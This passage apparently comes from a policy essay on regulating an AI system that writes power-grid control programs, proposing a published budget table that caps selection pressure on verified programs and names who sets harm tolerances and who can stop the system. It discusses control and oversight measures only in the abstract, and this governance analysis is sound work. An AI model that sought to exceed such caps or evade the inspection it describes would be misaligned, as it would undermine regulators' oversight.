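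A regulator should also hold back some of the tolerance at the start for new operators. The NRC's advisory committee supported a useful rule of thumb that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10 percent of any numerical safety objective. With a shared tolerance of 1 percent, that rule would give one operator at most 0.1 percent, and therefore a cap of 10.

### What to publish

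A published budget should let an outsider recalculate the cap and see who chose each input. The table shows what such a budget might contain for the running example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | The versions of the model, specification, world model and verifier |
| Harms covered | Any blackout outside the operator's area, including those that need several programs |
| Harms not covered | Damage that takes more than two years to appear |
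| Tolerated harm D | 1% over the full period, chosen by the regulator after a public consultation |
| Share of any common limit | All of it, because no other operator borders the same region |
| Decisions T and unit | One million programs, one a minute, with a full reset each night |
| Base distribution | Programs that pass the check, before any ranking |
| Base harm rate p | At most 10⁻¹⁰ per program, with the evaluator's name, method, data and confidence level |
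| Harms that build up within a day | Negligible next to 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ a day, with separate evidence |
| Budget | A ratio cap of 100 (6.64 bits) per day, not a KL limit |
| Selection that counts | All draws that passed the check, including repeated searches and programs that engineers rejected |
| Required performance | 95% success with a base success rate of 1%, which needs a cap of at least 95 |
| Compliance | Who inspects the search records, how often, and who can stop the system |
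| Changes | What triggers a review, and every earlier version of the statement |

The cap applies per day because the statement covers harms that need several programs, and the nightly reset keeps those harms from building up over more than a day. If the operator wanted to cap each minute's program at 100 instead, it would have to move those harms to the "not covered" row, where the neighbours could see them.

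Each entry should also have a date. If the required performance has an earlier date than the tolerance, readers can ask whether someone chose the tolerance to fit the task.
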